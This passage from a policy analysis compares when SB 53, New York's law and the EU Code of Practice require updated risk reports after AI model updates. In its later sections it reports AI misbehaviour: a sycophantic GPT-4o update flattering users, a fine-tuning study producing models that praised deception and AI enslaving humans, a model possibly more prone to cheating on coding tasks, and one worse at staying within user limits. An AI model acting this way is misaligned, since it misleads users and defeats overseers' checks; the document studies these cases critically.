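The change gave Anthropic more discretion over individual updates. An outsider with the right figures could have checked the fourfold rule by arithmetic, which isn't possible with "significantly more capable." Those figures are hard to get, though, because efficiency is difficult to measure and companies rarely publish it. The new schedule does, however, limit how long Anthropic can wait before it publicly discusses a released model's risks, even if it considers every update minor.

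### One update under two tests

Suppose version 4 of the chat company's model completes 45% of a set of long programming tasks and version 4.1 completes 60%. The score on the company's hacking tests rises from 30% to 36%, which leaves the model in OpenAI's second cyber tier. The company keeps the same filters for hacking requests, and version 4.1 is its most capable model.

Under Anthropic's test, the company would probably have to publish an analysis when it released version 4.1, because the model is much better at programming than any model whose risks the company has already analyzed. This would be true even if the company found that the risks had barely changed.

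Under OpenAI's test, the gain in programming could undermine OpenAI's reasons for accepting the risks, so the company would have good grounds to reassess those reasons. If it found that version 4.1 is in the same tier and has the same filters, and that the original reasons still hold, it could leave the report unchanged. Anthropic's test would therefore probably lead to a public document, but OpenAI's might not.

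The results can also be reversed. Suppose the company already sells a larger version 5, which completes 75% of the programming tasks, and has published an analysis of its risks. Because version 4.1 is less capable than this already analyzed model, Anthropic's test requires no separate analysis. But suppose the company accepted version 5's risks only because strict filters block most hacking requests, while version 4.1 has looser filters. If version 4.1's hacking score also rises to 55%, the company's reasons for accepting version 4's risks may no longer hold. OpenAI's test would then call for a new assessment and probably an updated report.

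Anthropic's test is likely to miss a smaller model with weak safeguards, at least until the next Risk Report. OpenAI's test can miss a large gain in capability if the company believes its safeguards are adequate. Which weakness matters more depends partly on how much one trusts a company's judgment of its own safeguards. If SB 53's reports are meant to let outsiders check that judgment, there is a good case for requiring a report after a large gain in capability, even when the company thinks the risk is unchanged.

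### Should developers set their own criterion?

The main argument for letting developers decide whether a change is substantial is that they know more than legislators about what an update has changed. They have the test results, the training records and the engineers who built the model. Singer and colleagues see SB 53's reliance on developers as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may lock in ineffective rules and governments that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. Gallagher reports a related argument from Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI. Ball thinks the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so it may be a strength that SB 53 does not prescribe them.

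Anthropic's record gives this argument some support. The company issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. If legislators had copied the fourfold compute rule into SB 53, California would now be enforcing a test that Anthropic itself had dropped. A fixed test score could have a similar problem. OpenAI treats a single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better scaffolding or prompting may later bring out more. A statute that set the line at 50% on a particular hacking test, for example, could miss a model that scored 45% on release day and 60% a month later with better scaffolding.

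Critics reply that developers have a stake in whether a change counts as substantial. Gallagher argues that when companies write safety rules and also judge whether they have followed them, competition pushes them towards weaker rules. She cites Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy. Karnofsky wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

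That evidence is only partly relevant to reports on updates. Karnofsky was describing a policy under which a finding of dangerous capability could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors kept building. A company that calls an update substantial under SB 53 only has to publish a report, and it can often reuse earlier tests. The pressure to call an update minor is therefore probably weaker, but it still exists because a report can delay a launch, reveal poor test results or give critics a statement to challenge.

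SB 53 may also encourage vagueness, because a precise criterion is easier to break than a loose one. If a company promises a report whenever a hacking score rises by 10 points, anyone who obtains the scores can tell whether it kept its word, whereas a company that promises a report after a "material" change can argue that a particular change wasn't material. A careful lawyer would presumably recommend the vaguer wording even to a company that planned to report often.

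Developers still have some discretion when the criterion is a number. According to Gallagher, xAI set a rule in August 2025 against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply because the model was meant for coding. That rule concerned deployment rather than reports on updates, but a company with a numerical criterion for updates could likewise argue that the criterion doesn't cover a particular model.

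Because the frameworks are public, outsiders can criticize vague ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Such comparisons may embarrass a company into writing a clearer rule, but they are less useful for checking whether the company applied its rule correctly, because that requires knowing what each update changed. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from the advocacy group ARI, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

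A developer can also change its criterion. If it materially modifies its framework, SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It could therefore raise its threshold shortly before a release that would have met the old one, and explain the change several weeks later. OpenAI promises to present material changes to a board committee and to publish a changelog within 30 days. Under its stricter voluntary policy, Anthropic publishes each new version by the date it takes effect. Some revisions may never appear in a changelog. *Silent Revision* (2026) attempts to measure undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks.

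The argument from expertise also doesn't show that the experts must work for the company that has to report. Gallagher points to American accounting, where a specialist nonprofit writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. A similar body could set the criterion for a substantial modification and revise it more often than a legislature could. No such body exists for AI, and it would need access to test results that companies now keep private.

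On balance, developers' knowledge is a good reason to let them choose and run the tests, but a weaker reason to let them decide how large a change must be before they must publish a report. That decision depends on how much the public should know about a model's risks, and engineers have no special authority on that question.

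## When does the EU require a new or updated Model Report?

A company that has signed the Code gives the AI Office a Model Report when it first places a model on the EU market. It must update that report if it has good reason to think that its case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. It must also update the reports on its most capable models every six months, with some exceptions. The Commission counts later versions as the same model, so when the chat company releases version 4.1, it has to check whether its report on version 4 needs updating, but it doesn't have to write a new one.

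### When a later version is still the same model

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) define a model's lifecycle as beginning when its large pre-training run starts. Anything the provider, or others on its behalf, then do to the model is part of the same lifecycle, whether before or after release. The Commission chose this broad reading because techniques such as distillation and merging weights make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins.

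Version 4.1 was built from version 4's pre-training run, so it is the same model. If the company starts a new pre-training run and calls the result version 5, that is a new model with its own report. The amount of later training makes no difference. If version 4 took 9 × 10^25 operations and the company used another 9 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the result would still be the same model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the final guidelines with the consultation draft, notes that the compute threshold for a new model applies only when another company modifies the original.

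The Code takes a similar approach. According to its glossary, one model may have many versions, fine-tuned for different purposes or equipped with different tools or safeguards. A signatory assessing risk has to consider the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced, the most widely used and those with few or no safeguards. Its Model Report describes all the versions on the market or in use and how their risks and safeguards differ.

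A developer could argue that a distilled model is either a new model or a version of its parent. If a developer trains a small model from random weights on a large model's answers, the small model arguably has its own pre-training run and its own lifecycle. But the Commission mentions distillation as a way a provider may develop a "model", and its rules for counting compute allow for a parent model that "coincides" with the distilled one. If the small model is separate, the developer may leave out the compute that trained the parent but must count the compute that generated any private training data, including discarded answers. A small model that took 2 × 10^24 operations to train, on answers that took another 2 × 10^24 to generate, would total 4 × 10^24 and fall below the European threshold of 10^25. If the small model is a version of the large one, the large model's report has to cover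 it.

As under the state laws, further training can bring a model into the regime for the first time. A provider whose model took 8 × 10^24 operations to train must keep monitoring its compute. If it plans another 3 × 10^24, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the total will pass 10^25. The Code requires the first Model Report before a model reaches the market. The original model is already on sale, but the Code uses "model" only for models with systemic risk, so the sensible reading is that the provider must finish the report before it releases the update.

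The Commission's broad reading may help companies with older models. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and the guidelines apply this to such models "throughout their entire lifecycle". On one interpretation, a version released in late 2026 also has until August 2027 if it comes from the same pre-training run as a model that was on sale in July 2025. That would reward companies for retraining an old base model instead of training a new one, and it would be odd for the newest version of a leading model to escape the rules this way.

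The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they don't bind providers and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two later dates for guidelines on general-purpose models, 28 April and 18 July 2026. It is unclear whether these dates refer to a revision, because Mayer Brown reports the same compute criterion as the 2025 text.

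### When another company modifies the model

An engineering firm might license version 4 and train it further for its own customers. The Commission would consider the firm the provider of the modified model only if it had significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

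Version 4 took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, so the threshold is one third of that, or 3 × 10^25. A firm that fine-tunes it with 10^24 operations, about 1 percent of the original compute, has no provider's duties. A firm that uses 4 × 10^25, or 44 percent, becomes a provider. Because version 4 is a model with systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model is one too, so the firm must notify the Commission and manage the model's risks itself. The threshold depends on the size of the original model because a larger model needs more compute to learn from the same data. For a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^24.

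A firm often won't know how much compute went into the model it licensed. If it can't estimate the figure either, its limit is a third of the systemic-risk threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. (For models without systemic risk, the fallback is a third of 10^23.) The fallback is much stricter for a large model. Suppose a firm adds 10^25 operations to version 4. That is 11 percent of the original compute, which is well under the usual limit, but it is three times the fallback limit that applies if the firm can't find or estimate the original figure. A developer that keeps its compute figures secret may therefore cause some of its customers to count as providers.

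The criterion can also miss dangerous modifications, such as fine-tuning that uses little compute but removes a model's refusals. The Commission could still treat the modifier as a provider, because the underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk and the one-third threshold is only indicative. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines says more flatly that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they pass one third. A firm that relied on the FAQ would have a reasonable complaint if the Commission then applied the broader test.

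The original developer probably still has to consider the risk from smaller modifications. The European Commission justifies the one-third threshold partly by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a heavy modification will change the risk, which implies that it should foresee the effects of lighter ones. The Code requires signatories to have safeguards that are sufficiently robust against fine-tuning meant to remove them, and it counts use by others as part of a model's "use". If thousands of people adopt a modified copy of version 4 that no longer refuses hacking requests, the chat company may have to update its own report.

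Some customers fine-tune a model through the developer's online service and never hold the weights. The Commission would decide case by case who counts as the modifier, but it suggests that control over the weights may be important. The developer usually has that control, so the modified copy would probably count as another version of the developer's model.

### What makes an update necessary

A signatory's justification for accepting a model's risks must allow a margin for error, and its Model Report lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. Measure 7.6 of the Code then requires it to update the report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the justification "has been materially undermined". Samwald and colleagues give five examples of such grounds:

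- One of the conditions that the signatory listed in advance has come about.
- The model's capabilities, propensities (tendencies such as deceiving people) or affordances have changed materially or will do so. This may happen through further post-training, access to additional tools or an increase in inference compute.
- People are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways, or will do so.
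- A serious incident or a near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- Something else has cast doubt on the risk assessment, such as much better methods of evaluation or evidence that the old tests don't predict how the model behaves in real use.

The second ground matters most for product updates, and it covers changes that leave the weights untouched. The last two can arise even when the signatory has changed nothing. Because an incident with a "similar model" counts, one laboratory's accident may oblige a competitor to update its report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Any signatory with a comparable model would have had reason to check whether its justification still held.

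It is debatable whether a material change in capability alone requires an update. Read literally, the Code requires one, because it lists such a change as an example of the grounds for an update. A signatory could reply that much better poetry translation is a material change that doesn't undermine the case that the model's risks are acceptable, and that, by its own terms, the Code is to be interpreted in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. That reply seems right for poetry but is weaker for a capability that bears on one of the identified risks, such as finding software flaws. The signatory may believe that its filters still make that risk acceptable, but the full assessment is meant to test that belief.

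Version 4.1 is such a case, because its hacking score rose by 6 points while its filters stayed the same. Under OpenAI's framework, the company could reassess the risks and conclude that the old report is still adequate. The Code is stricter, because once there are grounds, the signatory "will update" the report and must carry out a full risk assessment. A company that wants to avoid the update therefore has to argue that the higher score gave it no grounds in the first place. The Code doesn't define "materially", so it provides no numerical threshold for deciding whether the company is right.

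Much of the evidence comes from the lighter tests that signatories run at trigger points they choose under Measure 1.2. These tests can be automated and don't have to meet the Code's standards for rigorous evaluation. The chat company might run its hacking tests every month and whenever it gives the model a new tool. If the scores rose sharply, it would have to test more widely or begin a full assessment. The company must also consider serious incidents and monitor how people use the model after release, for example by collecting complaints, paying people who find faults and searching public forums for signs of misuse.

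A company that chooses undemanding trigger points will have fewer grounds to update its report. The main check is that the company must describe and justify its trigger points in its framework, which the AI Office receives in full. The AI Office's first formal requests for information, in August 2026, also covered outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

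### When the update has to be ready

If a deliberate change to the model makes the update necessary, the signatory must finish both the full risk assessment and the updated report before making the change available. If the update is necessary for another reason, such as an incident, the signatory has "a reasonable amount of time" from when it learns of that reason.

The Code treats 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, and it generally requires independent evaluators as well as the company's own testers. A company that releases a new version every few weeks would struggle to repeat all of this each time, but it can keep any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. If version 4.1 had changed only in its programming and hacking abilities, the company could probably keep most of its work on biological weapons, after checking that those results still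 held.

The AI Office may not receive the update until after the release. Measure 7.7 gives the signatory five business days to send the update after confirming it, which means after it has all the approvals required by the company's own procedures. The signatory can take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and the signatory sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must include the reasons for accepting the risks and any material changes to the wider risk landscape, but can omit the test results.

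Suppose the chat company confirms its update and releases version 4.1 on the same Monday. The AI Office would normally have the full report by the following Monday. If the 15 days are added to the five, as the wording suggests, a delayed report could arrive four weeks after the release. Measure 7.7 never requires the company to wait for the AI Office's approval, so requiring the company to finish first mainly ensures that the assessment exists before the release.

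| What has happened | When the signatory must finish | When the AI Office must have the report |
|---|---|---|
| A new model is going on the market | Before release | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| A deliberate change has undermined the justification | Before the change reaches the market | Within five business days of confirmation, or up to 15 more with an interim report |
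| Something else has undermined the justification | Within a reasonable time of learning of it | The same |
| Six months have passed, for one of the signatory's most capable models | In time for the six-month deadline | At least every six months |

### The six-monthly update

The last row of the table applies even if nothing has undermined the justification. If a model is among the signatory's most capable on the market, the signatory must provide an updated report at least every six months, based on a full risk assessment. This catches small changes that add up, even if none was material on its own.

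The Code has three exceptions to its fixed schedule, which could otherwise take safety engineers away from testing to rewrite documents about models whose risks haven't changed.

A signatory can skip updating its Model Report if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed since the last report. OpenAI's framework has a similar exception for capabilities that haven't *materially* changed, but the Code has no such qualifier. Almost any further training changes a model's capabilities a little, and a new tool changes its affordances, so the Code's exception is really for models that the company hasn't changed. A signatory that followed OpenAI's wording could skip report updates that the Code requires.

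The second exception applies if the signatory will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month. This makes sense because the new model will come with its own report. If the launch is delayed by two months, the company no longer meets the condition and should presumably produce the overdue update. Companies that launch a new top model every few months may rarely reach the six-month deadline, because the older model may no longer be among their most capable.

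### How far does the "similarly safe" exception reach?

The third exception, which depends most on the signatory's own judgment, covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code was published on 10 July 2025, or have passed a full risk assessment documented in a Model Report that the AI Office has received. The signatory must also know enough about the reference model's design, behaviour and safeguards, and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.

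The signatory then compares the two models. It must not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm. The new model must not score more than negligibly higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, although the signatory may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. There must also be no known difference, such as a new tool or a weaker filter, that could foreseeably raise the risk materially. The signatory can skip the six-monthly update only if the new model meets these conditions for every systemic risk the signatory has identified, so a model that is safer in three areas but raises the risk of cyberattacks doesn't qualify.

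A signatory can apparently compare a model with its own earlier version. For such comparisons, the Code's glossary treats "model" as a single version, so version 4 could be the reference for version 4.1. This would suit an update that only made the model cheaper to run. The comparison would be harder to use for the actual version 4.1, whose hacking score rose from 30% to 36%. With 200 tasks, that difference could easily be chance, since its standard error is nearly 5 points. But the Code requires signatories to allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement error, so the company can't rely on a noisy test to show that nothing has changed. It would have to run more tasks or argue that a real 6-point gain wouldn't materially increase the risk.

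The exception probably doesn't let a company move the reference a little with each update. If the company excused version 4.1 from a full assessment by comparing it with version 4, then version 4.1 hasn't passed a full assessment and can't be the reference for version 4.2. The company would have to compare version 4.2 with version 4 instead, so gains too small to matter in a single update would eventually show up in the comparison.

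The Code leaves a gap for older models. A signatory can use a model released before 10 July 2025 as a reference model even if that model was never assessed under the Code, provided that the signatory knows enough about it and has no grounds to think it unsafe. A company's newest flagship will presumably beat such a model on most relevant tests, so the company can't rely on the comparison. The gap matters more for smaller, cheaper models that match the best models of mid-2025.

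The exception excuses a signatory only from the six-monthly update. A signatory with grounds to doubt its justification must still update its Model Report under the main duty in Measure 7.6. The exception and this duty will rarely conflict, because a model with new and serious grounds for concern would usually fail the exception's comparison too.

The exception also applies beyond the six-monthly deadline. A signatory that classes a model as similarly safe can skip independent outside evaluations, and it doesn't have to give outside researchers free access to the model after release or publish a summary of its report. One internal judgment can therefore remove several of the checks that might have shown it to be wrong. The signatory must justify the judgment in the Model Report, but if it uses the exception to skip an update, there is no new report to put the justification in. The AI Office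 could ask for the reasoning, because signatories have to keep track of their key decisions, but it would first need to know that the signatory had made such a judgment.

If a reference model later loses its status, for example because an incident shows that its risks aren't acceptable, the signatory has six months to find another one or complete the work it skipped. That is a long time for a model that has just lost the basis for its safety claim, although Measure 7.6 may require an update sooner if the incident also undermines the justification for the newer model.

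### What the AI Office and the public see

An updated report has to bring the whole Model Report up to date, including the description of each version, the system prompt, the reasons for accepting the risks, the safeguards and their limits, and all the evaluation results needed to understand the risks. For each relevant evaluation, the signatory includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs so that officials can judge the results for themselves. The signatory also describes how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, and adds a changelog with a version number, a date, and an explanation of how and why it updated the report.

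The AI Office can therefore compare successive reports on the same model and see whether each update was as small as the company claimed. California's law gives nobody an equivalent set of reports. Signatories submit their reports through the secure platform EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

The public may not see a Model Report or its updates, even in summary. Under Measure 10.2, a signatory publishes a summary of its Model Report, and of later updates, only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary describes the risk assessment and safeguards at a high level, and can leave out anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Code doesn't specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so the signatory will make the initial decision. A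 customer who notices that a new version of a model is better at hacking may not be able to find out whether the company updated its report.

### Signatories and everyone else

The European Commission publishes the official text of the safety chapter and a list of signatories on its page about the Code. In September 2026 the list had 21 companies, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported that xAI called other parts of the AI Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation". The April 2026 list had 28 companies, but several small firms have since been removed. The safety chapter imposes duties only for models with systemic risk, and many signatories probably don't have one, so the number of signatories matters less than it seems to. Meta, which competes at the frontier, is still not on the list.

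Companies that haven't signed the Code of Practice don't have to provide a Model Report under Measure 7.6, but Article 55 of the AI Act still applies to their models with systemic risk. Like signatories, they must evaluate these models, mitigate their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. However, Article 55 doesn't set a five-day deadline, a six-monthly schedule or a list of grounds for an update.

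Such a company may still have to assess and document an update. The European Commission reads Article 55 as a duty to assess and mitigate risks continuously throughout a model's life, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions, which would surely include releasing a much more capable version. Article 53 separately requires the company to keep its technical documentation up to date. If Meta retrained a model with systemic risk and made it much better at finding software flaws, Meta would have to assess and record the change. It could choose its own format and wouldn't have to send the AI Office a report before or after each such release.

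The Commission expects companies outside the Code to report the measures they have taken and explain why these are adequate, for example by comparing them point by point with the Code. It also warns that they may receive more requests for information, including about modifications to their models. A company that stays outside the Code to avoid paperwork could therefore have to explain its updates one at a time, depending on how many requests the AI Office sends.

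Signing the Code also gives a company less legal protection than CSET's account suggests. In its guidelines, the Commission reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards, formal technical standards that European bodies have not yet completed for these models. Signatories get a simpler way to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission will focus on whether they follow the Code. If the chat company signed and then released version 4.1 without an update that Measure 7.6 required, it would have broken a voluntary commitment. To fine it, the Commission would still have to show that the company had broken the Act, most likely by failing to assess a risk that had changed.

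## Does a new checkpoint or further training require a fresh report?

Neither the state laws nor the Code requires a fresh report just because further training has produced new weights. Whether one is required depends on whether the training has substantially modified the model or, under the Code, undermined the case for accepting its risks.

A developer may save hundreds of checkpoints during training and release only one. The others need no transparency report, because the reporting duty begins with deployment. But the duty can also arise when a developer releases new weights under an existing name, as OpenAI did in August 2026 with its model GPT-5.6 Sol. ChatGPT users got a new version, while users of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, kept the earlier one. The safety document for the update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), calls the two versions "August" and "July" to tell them apart.

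### What developers published with recent upgrades

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, and published a supplement to the Claude Opus 4 system card. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) calls the update incremental and refers readers to the earlier card for the testing methods. Opus 4.1 met neither the fourfold compute rule nor the six-month rule in Anthropic's policy at the time, so the policy didn't require comprehensive tests. Anthropic ran automated tests anyway and found mostly small differences. The share of harmful requests that got a harmless response rose from 97.27% to 98.76%, and the model cooperated about 25% less often with extreme misuse. Anthropic also thought Opus 4.1 might be somewhat more likely to cheat on coding tasks.

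Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, has the same ".1" in its name but came with a full system card of more than 200 pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls it "a new large language model" and reports that it matched or beat its predecessor across Anthropic's cyber tests. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cyber evaluations.

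OpenAI's documents vary as much as Anthropic's. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol got its own card, which was narrower than the usual card for a new model. OpenAI did not rerun its tests of AI self-improvement, on the grounds that the August version performed much like the July one on several tests of intelligence. It also skipped one biology test because the results of two others had already settled the classification.

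OpenAI first covered GPT-6 Sol in an appendix, which it added on 22 September to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for a larger model. When it updated GPT-6 Sol two weeks later, it published a separate card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). For GPT-6.1 Terra, it again used a supplement, the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). GPT-6.2 has a full card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which assesses its biological, cyber and self-improvement capabilities.

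GPT-6.1 Sol is harder to classify. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* calls it "an upgrade to GPT-6 Sol" and has a section on deploying it safely. The changes in performance were large. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*, it more than doubled its predecessor's score on a test of scientific work, and its failure rate in a safety test of computer use fell from 17.4% to 4.3%. Because a transparency report can be part of a larger document, a release without its own system card wouldn't by itself show a breach.

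An addendum can therefore serve as a transparency report, but only if it has the required contents. The California Legislature requires the report itself to "contain" the basic facts about the model, so an addendum that left them out and referred readers to last year's card would arguably fall short. OpenAI's August card covers several of these facts in a footnote with the company's website, its support contact, and links to its usage policies and a list of languages. The footnote suggests OpenAI wrote the card with California's list in mind, although the card doesn't say so. Including these facts would also be a sensible precaution for a company unsure whether its update was substantial.

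### How much can two checkpoints differ?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through the same simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. The first checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and a later one in 6 of 10, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI concluded that later iterations of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates of what frontier models can do.

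Ten attempts with each checkpoint are too few to establish much. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65% for the first checkpoint and from about 26% to 88% for the second. If the two were equally capable, a gap this large would still appear by chance about 37% of the time. To have a good chance of distinguishing a true rate of 30% from one of 60%, AISI would have needed about 42 attempts with each checkpoint, which gets expensive when a single attempt can use up to 100 million tokens.

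Other results make it more likely that the checkpoints really differ. The first checkpoint never completed AISI's second simulated network, while the later one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. If the first also had ten attempts, the probability that chance would produce so large a combined gap falls to about 7%. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks. It found that the early checkpoint was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and that the later one was much stronger, about seven months ahead of the trend.

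Epoch AI explains, however, that the early checkpoint was internal and the stronger one was the version Anthropic gave to selected partners on 7 April, so this wasn't an update to a released product. AISI's first published results therefore understated what those partners could do with the model. This case doesn't settle whether Anthropic had to provide a second report, but it shows why it matters which checkpoint a developer has tested.

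SB 53 doesn't explicitly require developers to test the exact weights they deploy. Developers often test slightly earlier weights because testing takes time and training continues. The cyber results in OpenAI's August card come from "near-final, representative checkpoints", and OpenAI says it added no new training designed to advance cyber capabilities before launch. Anthropic tested the final snapshots of Fable 5.1 unless it specified otherwise.

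OpenAI's approach seems defensible when the developer discloses it and the remaining training is unrelated to the risk. It would be much harder to defend if the remaining weeks of training consisted of hacking exercises. Readers can judge this only if the report identifies the checkpoint and describes what the developer did to the model afterwards.

### Small training runs with large side effects

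In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, sometimes endorsing their doubts or encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, among other changes, it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

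The update looked good in OpenAI's automated tests and in trials with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it had expected the changes to be fairly subtle.

SB 53 wasn't yet in force, and sycophancy falls well outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The episode is still relevant because a developer has to decide whether an update is substantial by the time it deploys it, using whatever tests it has. OpenAI judged the update minor in good faith, then learned from its users after deployment that it wasn't. Under the Code, a signatory in that position would at least have to consider whether its report still held, because the model's propensities had changed in a way that may bear on harmful manipulation.

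Controlled experiments show that training on a narrow task can also change a model's behavior on other tasks. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with security flaws, without mentioning them. The examples contained nothing about the model's values or its attitude to people. The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

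On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as praising violent or deceptive conduct or arguing that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. Betley and colleagues also trained one model on secure code and another on the same flawed code, but with requests explaining that it was for a security class. Neither showed the effect, so the flawed code alone can't explain it. The model seems to have learned something more general from examples in which an assistant quietly harms its user.

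No careful developer would deliberately train a commercial model on such data, and the eight questions were chosen to bring out the effect, so 20% is not an estimate of how often an ordinary update goes wrong. But the experiment undermines the argument that an update is minor because the developer only trained the model on one small task. A developer that wants to rely on this argument should also test the model's behaviour outside that task.

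Gains in capability can also come with worse behaviour. Digital Trends reported that OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found it better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set. A developer that looked only at the coding scores would have seen only an improvement.

### Six small updates

Suppose the company in the earlier example, which treats a gain of 10 points as substantial, publishes a report when its model succeeds at 30% of a set of dangerous tasks. Six updates then add 4 points each, taking the model to 54%. Whether any of these updates needs a new report depends on the baseline from which the company measures gains.

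| Update | Success rate | Gain over the previous version | Gain over the last reported version | Gain over the original version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 38% | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 42% | 4 | **12: report** | **12: report** |
| 4 | 46% | 4 | 4 | **16: report** |
| 5 | 50% | 4 | 8 | **20: report** |
| 6 | 54% | 4 | **12: report** | **24: report** |

If the developer compares each update with the previous version, it never publishes a second report, although the model now succeeds almost twice as often. If it compares each update with the original, it must publish at every update from the third onwards, even when it published a report the month before.

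SB 53 doesn't settle which baseline is right. It refers to a substantially modified version of "an existing frontier model", which can fairly be read in two ways. The developer could say that the existing model is the one it was selling yesterday, which differs from today's by only 4 points. A critic could answer that all six updates are versions of the model it released at 30%.

The last reported version is probably the best baseline for California. The framework must explain when models are modified "enough to require disclosures", and the natural way to decide whether the public needs a new disclosure is to compare the updated model with the last one disclosed. If the baseline were instead the previous version, a developer could avoid reporting a 12-point gain by splitting it across three releases. A developer could still defend a framework that used the previous version, but it would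 be relying on a court to accept a test that a long series of small updates could never trigger.

New York's amended act is unclear on the same point. However, a framework that omits the baseline is arguably not detailed enough to satisfy the act, and the new state office could settle the question by rule.

The Code supports the last-report baseline more directly. A signatory has to check whether the justification in its current Model Report still holds, so small gains add up until it writes a new one. A fixed limit could make a new report necessary sooner. If the signatory had accepted the model's risks on condition that the success rate stayed below 45%, the fourth update would break that condition, although it added only 4 points.

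Anthropic's former policy shows that a developer can use the last comprehensively assessed model as a baseline. Anthropic had to compare Opus 4.1 with that model when assessing it. If Anthropic had released three small updates without a comprehensive assessment, the next comparison would have covered their combined effects.

A fixed baseline also makes testing easier. At the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 2,100 independent trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 34%. Detecting a rise from 30% to 42% would take only about 250. A developer that compares neighbouring versions on a few hundred tasks could honestly report no significant change six times in a row.

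The right baseline can be unclear when a developer sells several models. In its August card, OpenAI compares the safety of GPT-5.6 Sol with a June update of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced in ChatGPT, but relies on the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol for its self-improvement classification. Both comparisons make sense, because ChatGPT users want to know how the new model differs from the one they had, while safety researchers want to know whether the newest training has raised the upper limit of what the model can do. If a framework only committed the developer to comparing each update with "the previous model", it would be unclear which model to use.

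### Seven percent more compute

Compute is a poor substitute for measuring capability. If a developer adds 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning to a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the total rises by just under 7%, to 3.2 × 10^26.

By most of the compute tests that legislators or developers have considered, this is a minor update. It falls short of the 3 × 10^25 operations in California's vetoed SB 1047. To reach the threshold in Anthropic's former fourfold rule, the training would also have had to become 3.75 times as efficient. The European one-third criterion would set the threshold at 10^26 operations, but it applies only to outside parties that modify a model. SB 53's compute clause doesn't settle whether this update is substantial, because the model is already a frontier model and the clause doesn't define which modifications are substantial.

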